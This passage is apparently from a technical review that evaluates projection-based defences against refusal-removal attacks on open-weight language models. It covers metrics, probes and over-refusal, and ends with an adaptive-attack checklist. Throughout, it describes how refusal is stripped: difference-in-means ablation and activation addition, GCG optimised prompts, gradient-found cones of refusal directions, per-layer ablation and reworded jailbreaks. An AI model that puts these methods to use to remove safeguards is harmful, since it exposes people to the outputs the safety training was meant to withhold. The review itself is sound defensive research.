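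For the FJLT model, a random matrix that maps 128 numbers to 128 would serve the same purpose. Unless it is an exact rotation, it disturbs the head's scores without lowering the dimension. A Gaussian matrix would keep much of the disturbance, since its typical error for perpendicular vectors is about 9%, compared with 12.5% at K = 64. The Qwen2-0.5B experiment may have tested this by accident, because its listed K exceeds the length of a head. If that K is correct, disturbing the scores was enough to beat the fine-tuned control without lowering the dimension.

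The paper also lacks the sweep over K suggested earlier. That sweep would need several training runs at each K, because the spread between runs reaches 0.10 even among the defended 7B models. It would also need to keep the inserted layer in one position, because the same layer with K = 2,048 protects much less when placed later in the model.

The amount of retraining may also differ, even though the schedules are identical. The Llama-2 control starts as an intact model and trains on refusals in its own words, so it has little to learn. The FJLT model has to compensate for starting with a scrambled head in every layer. The loss described above also places more emphasis on tokens whose probability has fallen. The projected model's weights may therefore move much further from their original values than the control's, and that distance could matter more than the projection. One could measure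 the distance, or train a control until its weights had moved equally far.

Perhaps the most direct experiment would be to remove the projection after fine-tuning, which in the FJLT model only means restoring the head's full queries and keys. If the model then became easy to steer, the projection would be providing some of the protection during the attack. If it stayed resistant, the protection would come from the retrained weights, and the projection would have contributed only by disturbing the model during training.

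### Newer models and independent tests

Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023, and Gemma-1.1 and Qwen2 from 2024. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared refusal removal on Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with refusal removal on their predecessors, and found that the newer models were not uniformly harder to attack. No comparable test of the projection defences on newer models seems to exist, and no group other than Teo and colleagues appears to have published a replication, even on the original three models.

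Comparisons of defences have also left out the two projection defences. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven other defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, in what they describe as the largest evaluation of its kind so far. *Fool's Gold* (2026) discusses methods that protect refusal by spreading it over more tokens, retraining it under simulated ablation or hiding it behind a decoy, but it does not discuss projection.

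Brugere and colleagues' procedure would also be a harder test than the original one. Their attacker chooses the layer, the strength of the edit and the number of directions to remove, and they score each defence against the strongest setting that still leaves the model coherent. They train every defence with three random seeds and attack each result with three more, to separate variation between training runs from variation between attacks. Teo and colleagues' attacker also searches over layers and token positions, but uses one vector at its natural length.

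That extra freedom can matter. According to *Fool's Gold*, a defence called ART, which trains a model against simulated ablation at its most vulnerable layer, still had an escape rate of 0.49 to 0.68 against variants of ablation in its own evaluation. The projection defences have not been tested against such variants. Their protection is already uneven across the three 7B models, since the Bottleneck fails on Qwen2, the most recent of them.

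## Measuring what is retained and what is lost

A high refusal rate under attack is only weak evidence that a projection defence works, because a model that refuses everything, or can no longer write a sentence, also resists steering. Evaluating the defence also requires measuring what the model can still do for ordinary users and checking whether its internal safety signal has changed as the theory predicts. Each of these measures misses some things, and several of them disagree in the published results.

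### Refusal phrases and safety judgements

Teo and colleagues compute the refusal score by searching each answer for a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counting it as a refusal if it contains any of them. The search takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts as refusals answers that apologise and then give the instructions, and it misses refusals in unusual words. It may also favour fine-tuned models, because Gemma-1.1 and Qwen2 are trained on refusals written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose phrases are probably on the list.

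The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. It can flag an answer that apologises and then gives harmful instructions. But it checks only for harm, so it also counts evasive, off-topic or garbled answers as safe. After directional ablation, undefended Llama-2-7B gave a stock refusal on 6% of HarmBench requests, yet the classifier labelled 28% of its answers safe, so at least 22% counted as safe without a stock refusal. A model with no working defence can therefore have a safety score of 0.2 or 0.3.

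Comparing the two scores gives a rough check on both. If the refusal score is higher, the difference is the minimum share of answers that contain a refusal phrase but are unsafe. If the safety score is higher, it is the minimum share that are safe but contain no refusal phrase. The largest gap is for the Gemma Bottleneck after ablation on AdvBench, where the refusal score is 0.73 and the safety score is 0.24.

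Smaller conflicts between measures can also change a conclusion, such as which head is the better place for a projection. When Teo and colleagues moved the FJLT projection of Llama-2 to head 8, the model's refusal score under activation addition was 0.72 and its safety score was 0.48. With the projection in head 16, the refusal score was 0.55 and the safety score was 0.76.

Safety classifiers can also disagree with each other. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tested conditional activation steering, a defence that adds a refusal vector only when a prompt looks harmful. On Llama-3-8B, the HarmBench classifier found no harmful answers, while Llama Guard flagged 83% as harmful. The defence had severely damaged the model, reducing its accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K from 70% to 3%, so the classifiers may have disagreed because they treat broken text differently.

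It helps to count broken text separately from safe and harmful answers. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, had a language model sort answers into safe, jailbroken and non-comprehensible. *Centered Ablation* (2026) scores only fluent answers, but also reports how often the model's text collapses, and treats a collapse rate of 10% or more as unusable. The collapse rate has to be reported with the score, because otherwise a model that produced broken text on 90 of 100 prompts would be judged only on the other ten. Brugere and colleagues measure the directness of answers as well as their coherence, since a harm classifier also passes fluent answers that evade the question.

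### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, p_T, then

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log pₜ )

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. At 1.07, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 93%, and at 12.61 it is 8%.

Teo and colleagues compute perplexity on the models' answers to harmless prompts to check that the answers are coherent. They do not specify which model supplies the probabilities, but the values are so close to 1 that each model is probably scoring its own answers. A model that has just been trained on stock refusals will assign them high probability, which gives them low perplexity. Under attack, the fine-tuned control for the Llama-2 Bottleneck refuses 99% of harmless requests, yet its perplexity is 1.07, lower than the original model's 1.12 without an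 attack.

A model can also lose ability without its perplexity rising. Without any attack, the perplexity of Qwen2's answers falls from 1.44 in the original model to 1.36 in the FJLT version and 1.22 in the Bottleneck version, but both versions lose about two thirds of the original's accuracy in mathematics.

Perplexity on a fixed text is a better test, because a model cannot lower it by writing something simpler. On text from Alpaca, the perplexity of Llama-2 rises from 5.00 to 8.84 in the fine-tuned control, 10.58 in the FJLT model and 11.42 in the Bottleneck. The FJLT model is slightly less damaged than the Bottleneck by this measure, but it keeps only 8% of the original's accuracy in mathematics, compared with 87% for the Bottleneck. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so a single wrong digit in a long solution barely changes it but makes the answer wrong.

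Differences in perplexity are also hard to compare between models. On The Pile, a large public collection of text, perplexity rises from 529 in the original Gemma-1.1 to 1,923 in its FJLT version, and from 7.8 in the original Qwen2 to 53 in its Bottleneck version. The increase is larger for Gemma, but the projection did more damage to Qwen2, because the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by 1.93 in Qwen2 and by 1.29 in Gemma.

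### Task performance

Retained performance, the defended model's score on a task divided by the original model's score, measures lost ability more directly. One of the three tasks is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems scored by the percentage of correct answers. The other two are turning plain-language requests into SQL database queries and summarising chat conversations. Both are scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

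| Model | Version | Mathematics | SQL queries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original score | 24.26 | 14.31 | 23.89 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 91% | 93% | 89% |
| | FJLT | 8% | 48% | 31% |
| | Bottleneck | 87% | 100% | 93% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Original score | 50.64 | 88.22 | 35.67 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 79% | 62% | 84% |
| | FJLT | 29% | 8% | 27% |
| | Bottleneck | 90% | 84% | 97% |
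| Qwen2-7B | Original score | 82.03 | 96.82 | 30.94 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 99% | 100% | 113% |
| | FJLT | 34% | 85% | 101% |
| | Bottleneck | 34% | 15% | 106% |

The FJLT version of Llama-2 solves fewer than 2 problems in 100, compared with 24 for the original. The control, trained on the same refusals, solves 22, so the projection must account for most of the loss. This loss is large given that the method projects only one head out of 32 in each layer. Teo and colleagues suggest that the losses compound because every layer has a projected head. Qwen2 partly fits this explanation. Only 8 of its 28 layers have a projected head, and it keeps most of its ability to write SQL and summaries, but it still loses two thirds of its accuracy in mathematics.

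The Bottleneck does much better on Llama-2 and Gemma-1.1, where it keeps at least 84% of every score. Part of its advantage may come from its training data, because only the Bottleneck trains on harmless prompts with the original model's answers, which could help repair damage from the projection. Training the FJLT model on the same data would show how much of that model's loss can be repaired. On Qwen2, the Bottleneck loses most of its SQL and mathematics performance and also fails to stop the attack.

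The percentage of a score retained can be misleading when the original score is low. The Llama-2 Bottleneck retains 100% of the original model's SQL score, but that score is only 14, compared with 88 for the original Gemma-1.1 and 97 for Qwen2, so there was little ability to lose.

Ratios also overstate retention on tests where guessing earns points. A correction subtracts the guessing score g from both results:

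retained = (defended − g) / (original − g)

In Truong's experiment, the broken Llama-3-8B scored 33% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 69% for the original. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The broken model retained 48% of the original's raw score, but only 19% after correcting for guessing. Guessing hardly matters on GSM8K, because the model has to produce a number. On ROUGE-1, even a bad summary scores above zero, because it shares common words with a good one.

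Refusals can also lower a task score. If the Llama-2 FJLT model refused 28% of mathematics problems, as it does with ordinary instructions, and solved the rest as well as the original, it would keep 72% of the original accuracy. For refusals alone to reduce this to 8%, it would have to refuse 92% of the problems. Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers would show how much ability the model has lost.

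The proportion of a score retained also depends on the baseline. The Gemma control, fine-tuned on refusals without a projection, keeps only 62% of the original model's SQL score and 79% of its mathematics score, so the fine-tuning itself lowers performance. The Gemma FJLT model keeps 13% of the control's SQL score and 37% of its mathematics score. Comparison with the original model gives the total loss, and comparison with the control estimates how much of that loss the projection causes.

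### Over-refusal

Without any attack, the FJLT versions refuse harmless Alpaca prompts more often than their fine-tuned controls do, by 24 percentage points for Llama-2, 22 for Gemma-1.1 and 3 for Qwen2. The Bottleneck versions refuse at most 7% of these prompts.

This test probably overstates the Bottleneck's performance, because the Bottleneck is also trained on Alpaca prompts. Teo and colleagues do not report whether they kept the 100 test prompts out of the training set, and even new Alpaca prompts would resemble those used in training. The sample is also small, so a model that refuses none of the 100 prompts could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

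Alpaca prompts are an easy test for needless refusals, because few of them sound dangerous. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that do sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) edited steering vectors for traits such as power-seeking so that the vectors would do less damage to a model's safety. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards each trait, the refusal rate on Alpaca was no higher with the edited vectors than with the unedited ones, but on XSTest it was about 3 to 4 percentage points higher.

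The method limits both false refusals and changes to the steering vector's intended effect. In one experiment, removing both limits slightly reduced attack success, from 1.6 percentage points above the unsteered model's rate to 0.7 below it. But the false refusal rate rose from 1.8 points below the unsteered model's to 50.4 above it. Someone comparing the two versions by attack success alone would choose the one that refuses at least half of the harmless prompts.

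### Linear and nonlinear probes

The measures so far concern only what a model writes. To find out whether the defences change the safety signal itself, Teo and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using last-layer activations at the last prompt token. They then tested the probes on held-out prompts. For Llama-2 and Gemma-1.1, the probes were less accurate on the defended models than on the original models, as the theory predicts.

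Probe accuracy barely fell in the FJLT version of Qwen2, yet this version resists both steering attacks well, so lost separability cannot be the full explanation. The Bottleneck version also stayed nearly as separable as the original but resists poorly, so probe accuracy does not distinguish the successful defence from the unsuccessful one in Qwen2.

The probe results also lack a control model fine-tuned without the projection. The extra training on refusals might have caused the fall in Llama-2 and Gemma-1.1 even without a projection.

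The probes also cover only the last layer, whereas an attacker can choose whichever layer works best. In the last layer, the activation at the last prompt token directly determines the first token of the answer. If a defended model begins refusals and ordinary answers with the same token, the activations for the two groups may overlap there but remain far apart in a middle layer, where an attacker can still find a good vector. Probes at every layer, and especially at the position the attack selected, would be more informative. Probe accuracy should also be reported with the distance between the two groups' averages relative to the spread around them, because a difference-in-means attack relies on that separation.

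Teo and colleagues suggest that the defended models may encode safety nonlinearly, but they trained only linear probes. Training a small neural network as a probe on the same activations would test this. If it recovered harmfulness where linear probes failed, as happened with gender in Ravfogel and colleagues' word-vector experiment, that would be good evidence that the models encode it nonlinearly. If both kinds of probe failed, the information might be at another layer or token, or the network might be too weak to find it.

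A nonlinear probe can also learn a distinction that the language model has not yet made. If an activation only records the words of the prompt, a large enough probe may learn which words tend to be harmful. Training the same probe on the first layer's activations gives a baseline for how much it can learn by itself. Accuracy above this baseline still does not show that the model uses the information.

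### Plots of principal components

Teo and colleagues also plot activations along their first two principal components and check whether the harmful and harmless groups form separate clusters. These components are the directions along which the activations vary most, so the plot can leave out the direction that separates the groups. Suppose that along one direction each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are 4 units apart. A threshold halfway between the averages then classifies about 98% of prompts correctly. If the groups are the same size, the total variance along this direction is 1 + 4²/4 = 5. If the activations have variances of 9 and 6 along two other directions, a two-component plot shows only those two, and the groups look mixed.

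A plot can show that two groups are separate, but groups that look mixed may still separate along a direction that isn't plotted. In the undefended Gemma-1.1, for example, the groups separate only on the third component. In the defended Gemma models, the groups remain mixed on three components, but a fourth might separate them.

The plots are more useful for checking whether other concepts survived. In the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, activations form distinct groups for truthfulness and for emotion. The Bottleneck keeps both distinctions and mixes only the safety groups, while the FJLT model blurs all three. This matches the task results, where the Llama-2 Bottleneck keeps most of its abilities and the FJLT model loses most of them. The visible separation is fairly strong evidence that the Bottleneck preserves truthfulness and emotion. The blurring in the FJLT model could be partly an artefact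 of plotting only two components, but its poor task scores make real damage more likely.

### Which heads and layers to project

Teo and colleagues varied how many attention heads they projected in each layer of Llama-2. Each cell below gives the refusal score on harmful requests, followed by the perplexity of answers to harmless prompts, both under activation addition. For example, with four heads starting at head 8, the projection covers heads 8 to 11.

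| First projected head | One head | Four heads | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94, PPL 1.37 | 0.96, PPL 3.26 | 0.96, PPL 4.68 |
| 8 | 0.72, PPL 1.84 | 0.79, PPL 2.03 | 0.99, PPL 12.61 |
| 16 | 0.55, PPL 1.53 | 1.00, PPL 1.94 | 0.97, PPL 2.56 |
| 24 | 0.63, PPL 2.78 | 0.73, PPL 4.06 | 0.88, PPL 2.70 |

The average refusal score rises from 0.71 with one projected head to 0.87 with four and 0.95 with eight. Perplexity mostly rises too, although it falls between four and eight heads when the projection starts at head 24. Teo and colleagues conclude that a model with too many projected heads refuses everything and may overfit its training data. They also report that refusals of harmless prompts rise with the number of heads, but the averages, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.92, show no clear trend. The attack had already pushed these rates close to the maximum.

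The results for single heads weaken the case that the number of dimensions is what matters. Each model shortens queries and keys from 128 to 64 dimensions in one head per layer, but the refusal score ranges from 0.55 to 0.94 depending on which of the eight tested heads is shortened. The average is 0.76, not far above the fine-tuned control's 0.66, and shortening head 16 or head 24 gives a lower score than the control. The main results use head 0, the best of the eight.

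Choosing the best head on the same benchmark used for the main result tends to exaggerate that result. Head 0 also scores 0.94 on AdvBench and HarmBench, so its success is unlikely to be luck. But a developer who picked a head at random should expect considerably less protection.

How well the Bottleneck works depends just as much on where the new layer goes. Every version in the next table reduces Llama-2's activations from 4,096 dimensions to 2,048. The harmless column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses when the attacker steers towards refusal.

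| Inserted after layer (counting from 0) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 31 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

When the Bottleneck is placed at layer 25 or later, the model refuses 45–57% of harmful requests, about the same as or less than the fine-tuned control's 55%. Moving the Bottleneck three layers later than the first position raises refusals of harmless prompts from 30% to 75%.

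Teo and colleagues suggest that compressing later activations loses more because they contain richer information, and that an early projection leaves more layers to adapt to the loss. Another possible reason is that an attacker can steer the layers before a late Bottleneck. If the Bottleneck comes after layer 25, the layers before it have no projection to adapt to and may compute refusal much as they did in the original model. Both explanations attribute the protection to what other layers relearn, and neither requires those layers to have fewer dimensions.

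### Drawing a robustness–capability curve

Most defences have a setting that trades safety against usefulness, such as the number of projected heads or the target dimension K. To draw a robustness–capability curve, researchers train the defence at several values of this setting. They then plot each model's retained task performance without an attack against its refusal of harmful requests under the strongest attack. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The useful part of the curve is the set of models that no other model dominates.

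The capability plotted on this curve must be that of the unattacked model, because that is the model ordinary users get. The steered model's usefulness to an attacker is a separate measurement, and a model that complies but writes nonsense is of little use to them. The perplexities in the head experiment measure neither, because they come from harmless prompts steered towards refusal. Teo and colleagues report task scores at only one setting of each defence, so their results give separate points rather than a curve.

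| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused under activation addition | GSM8K accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 0.03 | 24.3% |
| | Fine-tuned control (FJLT settings) | 0.66 | 22.1% |
| | FJLT | 0.94 | 1.9% |
| | Bottleneck | 0.95 | 21.1% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Original | 0.41 | 50.6% |
| | Fine-tuned control (FJLT settings) | 0.37 | 39.8% |
| | FJLT | 0.90 | 14.8% |
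| | Bottleneck | 0.82 | 45.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 0.11 | 82.0% |
| | Fine-tuned control (FJLT settings) | 0.14 | 81.5% |
| | FJLT | 0.89 | 27.7% |
| | Bottleneck | 0.23 | 27.8% |

On Llama-2, the Bottleneck outperforms the FJLT model on both refusal of harmful requests and accuracy. On Gemma-1.1, the FJLT model's refusal rate is 8 percentage points higher, but its accuracy is two thirds lower than the Bottleneck's. On Qwen2, the FJLT model does better, refusing almost four times as many harmful requests as the Bottleneck with practically the same accuracy.

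Only a difference of about 0.1 percentage points in accuracy keeps the Qwen2 Bottleneck from being dominated. A sensible comparison treats differences smaller than the measurement error as ties. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so an accuracy near 22% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. By that standard, the Llama-2 Bottleneck and the fine-tuned control are tied on mathematics, and the Bottleneck is the better model because it refuses far more often under attack.

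Whether a defence is dominated can also depend on the task used to measure accuracy. In Truong's results for Llama-3-8B, the model defended with Circuit Breakers refuses slightly less after ablation than the undefended model. The undefended model is also more accurate on MMLU (69.1% against 68.3%), so it dominates Circuit Breakers on that task. It does not dominate on GSM8K, where Circuit Breakers is slightly more accurate (70.8% against 70.2%).

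Over-refusal needs to be plotted on its own axis or kept under a fixed limit. Limiting refusals to 5% of harmless prompts would rule out all three FJLT models and the Gemma Bottleneck, which refuses 7%. *Centered Ablation* compares two ways of amplifying refusal and finds that one allows fewer successful attacks while the other causes fewer false refusals. The better choice therefore depends on how many false refusals the developer will accept.

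### A measurement protocol

A single training run is not enough for any of these comparisons. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training recipe have different weaknesses. Its main experiments use three base models, each post-trained with four random seeds. A developer releases one model and not an average of five, so the worst run matters as well as the mean. A test of a projection defence could proceed as follows:

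1. Train the defended model, a fine-tuned control with the same data and schedule, and a control with an inserted layer or matrix that does not reduce the dimension. Use at least five seeds for each, and evaluate the original model alongside them.
2. Choose the head, layer, K and loss weights on validation prompts, then fix them before running the test prompts.
3. Recompute the attack for every trained model, with several samples of attack prompts. Let the attacker choose the layer and strength, and keep the strongest attack that leaves the text coherent.
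4. Sort answers to harmful requests into refusals, harmless non-refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text. Have people check a sample, including every answer on which the phrase search and the safety classifier disagree.
5. Without an attack, measure refusals on ordinary prompts and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Exclude any prompt used in training.
6. Without an attack, test mathematics, coding, summarisation and general knowledge. Count refusals separately from wrong answers, correct for guessing, and report scores relative to both the original and the fine-tuned control.
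7. Train linear and nonlinear probes on every layer of the original, defended and control models, and test them on new prompts. Report the distance between the group averages at the position the attacker chose.
8. Repeat the test at several values of K with everything else fixed. Plot every run, and report the mean, the worst run and the uncertainty from the limited number of prompts.

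## Attacks that do not rely on one linear direction

The steering tests so far all use a single difference-in-means vector. An attacker who has the weights can also change the prompt, look for other directions, edit several directions at once or retrain the model. These attacks should also fail if the projection defences made refusal harder to remove in general, but they should work about as well as before if the defences only made one vector less useful.

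### Optimised prompts

Teo and colleagues tested Llama-2 against one such attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request instead of editing activations or weights. It uses the model's gradients to search for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The attacker therefore needs the weights, as in a steering attack, but doesn't need a set of harmless prompts or a difference between averages.

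| Version of Llama-2-7B | GCG success rate | Harmful requests refused under activation addition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 3% |
| FJLT | 53% | 94% |
| Bottleneck | 43% | 95% |

The Bottleneck almost completely stops activation addition but makes no visible difference to GCG. The FJLT model does 11 percentage points worse than the original against GCG. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that their defences "may even inadvertently facilitate" such attacks.

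The apparent harm is uncertain because the paper gives no sample size, no spread between runs and no result for a fine-tuned control. If there were 100 requests per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so the 11-point difference could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the researchers searched for new strings on each defended model. If they reused strings from the original model, a fresh search would probably succeed more often. The lack of any benefit is easier to accept because there is a good reason to expect it.

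The search runs on the defended model, so its gradients already take the projection into account. Suppose a linear map W projects an activation x, and the rest of the model turns the result into a score h(Wx) for how likely it is to comply. The gradient of the score with respect to x is

Wᵀ ∇h(Wx)

This vector is perpendicular to the null space of W, so the projection removes no part of it. Encoding harmfulness nonlinearly doesn't prevent the search either, because gradients don't require the model to be linear. The added tokens can also change activations in many directions and layers at once, and these changes can differ between requests.

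It is less clear why the FJLT projection might make GCG easier. The projection adds random errors to the attention scores of one head in every layer, which could help a string of odd tokens draw attention away from the harmful words. The retraining might also tie refusal too closely to ordinary-looking harmful requests, since its 256 examples contain nothing like a GCG string. A control fine-tuned without the projection would help separate these explanations. If it did as badly as the FJLT model, the training data would be the more likely cause.

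The result is also some evidence against the idea that the FJLT model resists steering merely because it leans towards refusal. Such a lean would probably make the model harder to jailbreak by any method, but the model is not visibly harder to jailbreak with an optimised prompt.

### Refusal in several directions

The GCG results do not show whether better steering would work on the defended models. Research on undefended models suggests that it might, because the difference-in-means vector is only one of many directions that control refusal.

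Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal more likely. Ablating the direction had to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones unchanged. In chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of directions that largely met these requirements. A cone contains every vector of the form

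r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. With N = 2, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension grew.

An attacker can make the model comply by ablating just one of the effective directions, so the remaining directions do not keep refusal working. A defence that hides one direction leaves the attacker free to use another.

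These experiments also give some support to Teo and colleagues' idea that fewer dimensions help. Larger Qwen 2.5 models appeared to support higher-dimensional cones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the 14B model's 5,120 dimensions leave more room for separate refusal directions than the 1.5B model's 1,536. A smaller residual stream might therefore give an attacker fewer directions to choose from. But the attacker needs only one, and neither projection defence makes the residual stream smaller in the later layers.

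Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer.

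They found several directions that approximately met this condition with respect to the difference-in-means vector and to one another. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but all were much more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means vector. This is a more serious problem for a defence that hides one direction, because removing the difference-in-means signal from such a model would hardly weaken these other directions. Input text can also suppress them. GCG strings optimised to suppress one of these directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did.

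Wollschläger and colleagues caution that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They generated those answers with a difference-in-means attack. This would work poorly on a model that resists that attack, but they note that any effective attack could be used instead.

Their search shows that gradient descent can find refusal directions in spaces of several thousand dimensions, at least in models with ordinary safety training. This is relevant to the earlier example of four points with equal averages, where the protection depended on how hard it was to find the right direction to ablate. In many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large for a successful attack. The gradient method could limit those side effects and work at any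 chosen layer. When a difference-in-means attack fails on a defended model, the model may therefore still have a usable direction that the attack estimated poorly.

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) found that the way activations vary around their averages can carry usable signal that the difference of means does not capture. Their paper, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, shares two authors with the work on projection defences.

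### Smaller directions that support refusal

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones, then split the change into perpendicular components, ordered by size. With ordinary fine-tuning, one component accounted for most of the change in each of the first ten layers, and the number of components needed to explain that much was highest around layer 20.

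In the later layers, the largest component predicted well whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to the wording of jailbreaks, such as an imaginary setting or a role-play involving ChatGPT. Removing the sixth-largest component at layer 14 removed the model's learned ability to refuse one family of jailbreaks but did not affect how it handled the others. Pan and colleagues then suppressed most of the smaller components while leaving the dominant ones unchanged, and the model refused less often.

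A defence could therefore hide the dominant refusal direction perfectly and still fail, because the attacker can weaken the signals that feed into it. Pan and colleagues showed that rewording the prompt can have a similar effect. They had another language model rewrite jailbreaks to avoid the words that contributed most to refusal. After fine-tuning on 80 examples of each jailbreak, the target model still failed to refuse 42% of the reworded prompts, compared with at most 12% for the four other attacks they tested.

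The components describe only what this fine-tuning added, and the training concentrated on jailbreaks, so the model's response to a plainly worded request may depend less on the smaller components. The projection defences also rely on fine-tuning, and the same method could still show whether their retraining moved refusal to new linear directions or made it stop depending on linear directions.

### Redundancy across layers

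Refusal also seems to be spread over layers. In an informal replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful requests when the refusal direction from layer 12 was ablated at every layer, and on 97 again when each layer's own difference-in-means direction was ablated instead. It succeeded on 98 when layer 12 was left unedited and the other 31 layers had their own directions ablated, even though layer 12 had the strongest effect of any layer edited by itself.

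This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to edit any particular layer. It is weaker evidence that the model computes refusal several times, because the residual stream carries each layer's output forward. For example, an edit at layer 13 can delete most of what layer 12 wrote along the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not improve their attack, as one would expect if those directions mostly captured the same signal.

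In either case, protecting one layer is not enough. The replication also points to a gap in Teo and colleagues' ablation test, which deletes the same direction at every layer. In a retrained model, the refusal direction might change from one layer to the next. Deleting a single direction would then leave much of the signal intact in most layers, but an attack that used each layer's own direction could remove it.

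### A precedent from image classifiers

Projection has also been proposed as a defence for image classifiers, though the comparison with language models is only an analogy. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image with changes too small for a person to notice. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) proposed projecting the data onto its leading principal components and training the classifier on the result. The projection discards changes along low-variance directions, so the attacker has to alter the image in other ways.

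Bhagoji and colleagues argued that imposing a projection can change what a neural network classifier learns. The network's first layer is already linear and could learn the same projection by itself, but ordinary training doesn't optimise for robustness. The same argument could be made for the Bottleneck.

They reported that an attacker who knew about the defence needed twice the resources, and that the defence reduced accuracy on unaltered data by about 0.5–2% in most cases. They also acknowledged that attacks still succeeded at a non-negligible rate in some cases. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) later judged that the defence fails against attackers with full access to the model. The two assessments are compatible, since an attacker who needs twice the resources can still succeed. The later paper adds that image classification needs rich information, which a large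 reduction in dimension would damage, and that such reductions better suit narrower tasks, such as recognising whether an input belongs to one known class. A general-purpose language model has to handle a very wide range of tasks, and the FJLT model's losses in mathematics fit this concern.

The broader lesson came from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They examined ten methods for detecting altered images, three of which used principal component analysis, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

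- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the defence exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how the developer trained it, but not its parameters.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters too and designs the attack around them.

Six of the ten methods were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five did not increase robustness, three increased it slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

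One method retrained the classifier to recognise altered images of handwritten digits as a separate class. It caught 98.5% of new altered images when the attacker had targeted the original classifier. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the retrained classifier, their attack always worked, and the average change to an image was only 10% larger than for the original classifier. They also found that attacks using the most obvious objective often made a defence look far more robust than it was.

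A difference-in-means vector is the obvious choice for steering, so a projection defence that blocks it may still fail against other attacks. These defences are also weaker in two ways than projection defences for image classifiers. An altered image has to pass through the projection before it reaches the classifier, whereas a steering attacker can edit the residual stream after the projection. The steering attacker also doesn't have to keep the edit too small to notice, as long as the model still writes coherent text.

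Good evaluations of refusal defences now also adapt the attack to the defence and report the strongest result, as Brugere and colleagues did when comparing defences against ablation. Carlini and Wagner also warned against testing only on simple images of digits, where some defences looked better than they did on harder data. The equivalent for language models is to test defences on more than a few models from 2023 and 2024.

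### A fair adaptive test

Anyone who can steer an open-weight model has its parameters, so a fair test should assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge. Teo and colleagues tested only some of what such an attacker could do.

| What the attacker may do | Whether Teo and colleagues tested it |
|---|---|
| Recompute the difference-in-means vector on the defended model | Apparently yes |
| Choose the layer and token position | Yes |
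| Adjust the strength of activation addition | No |
| Use several directions, or a different one in each layer | No |
| Search for directions by gradient descent | No |
| Use knowledge of where the projection is | No |
| Retrain the defended model | No |
| Optimise the prompt | Yes, with GCG on Llama-2 |

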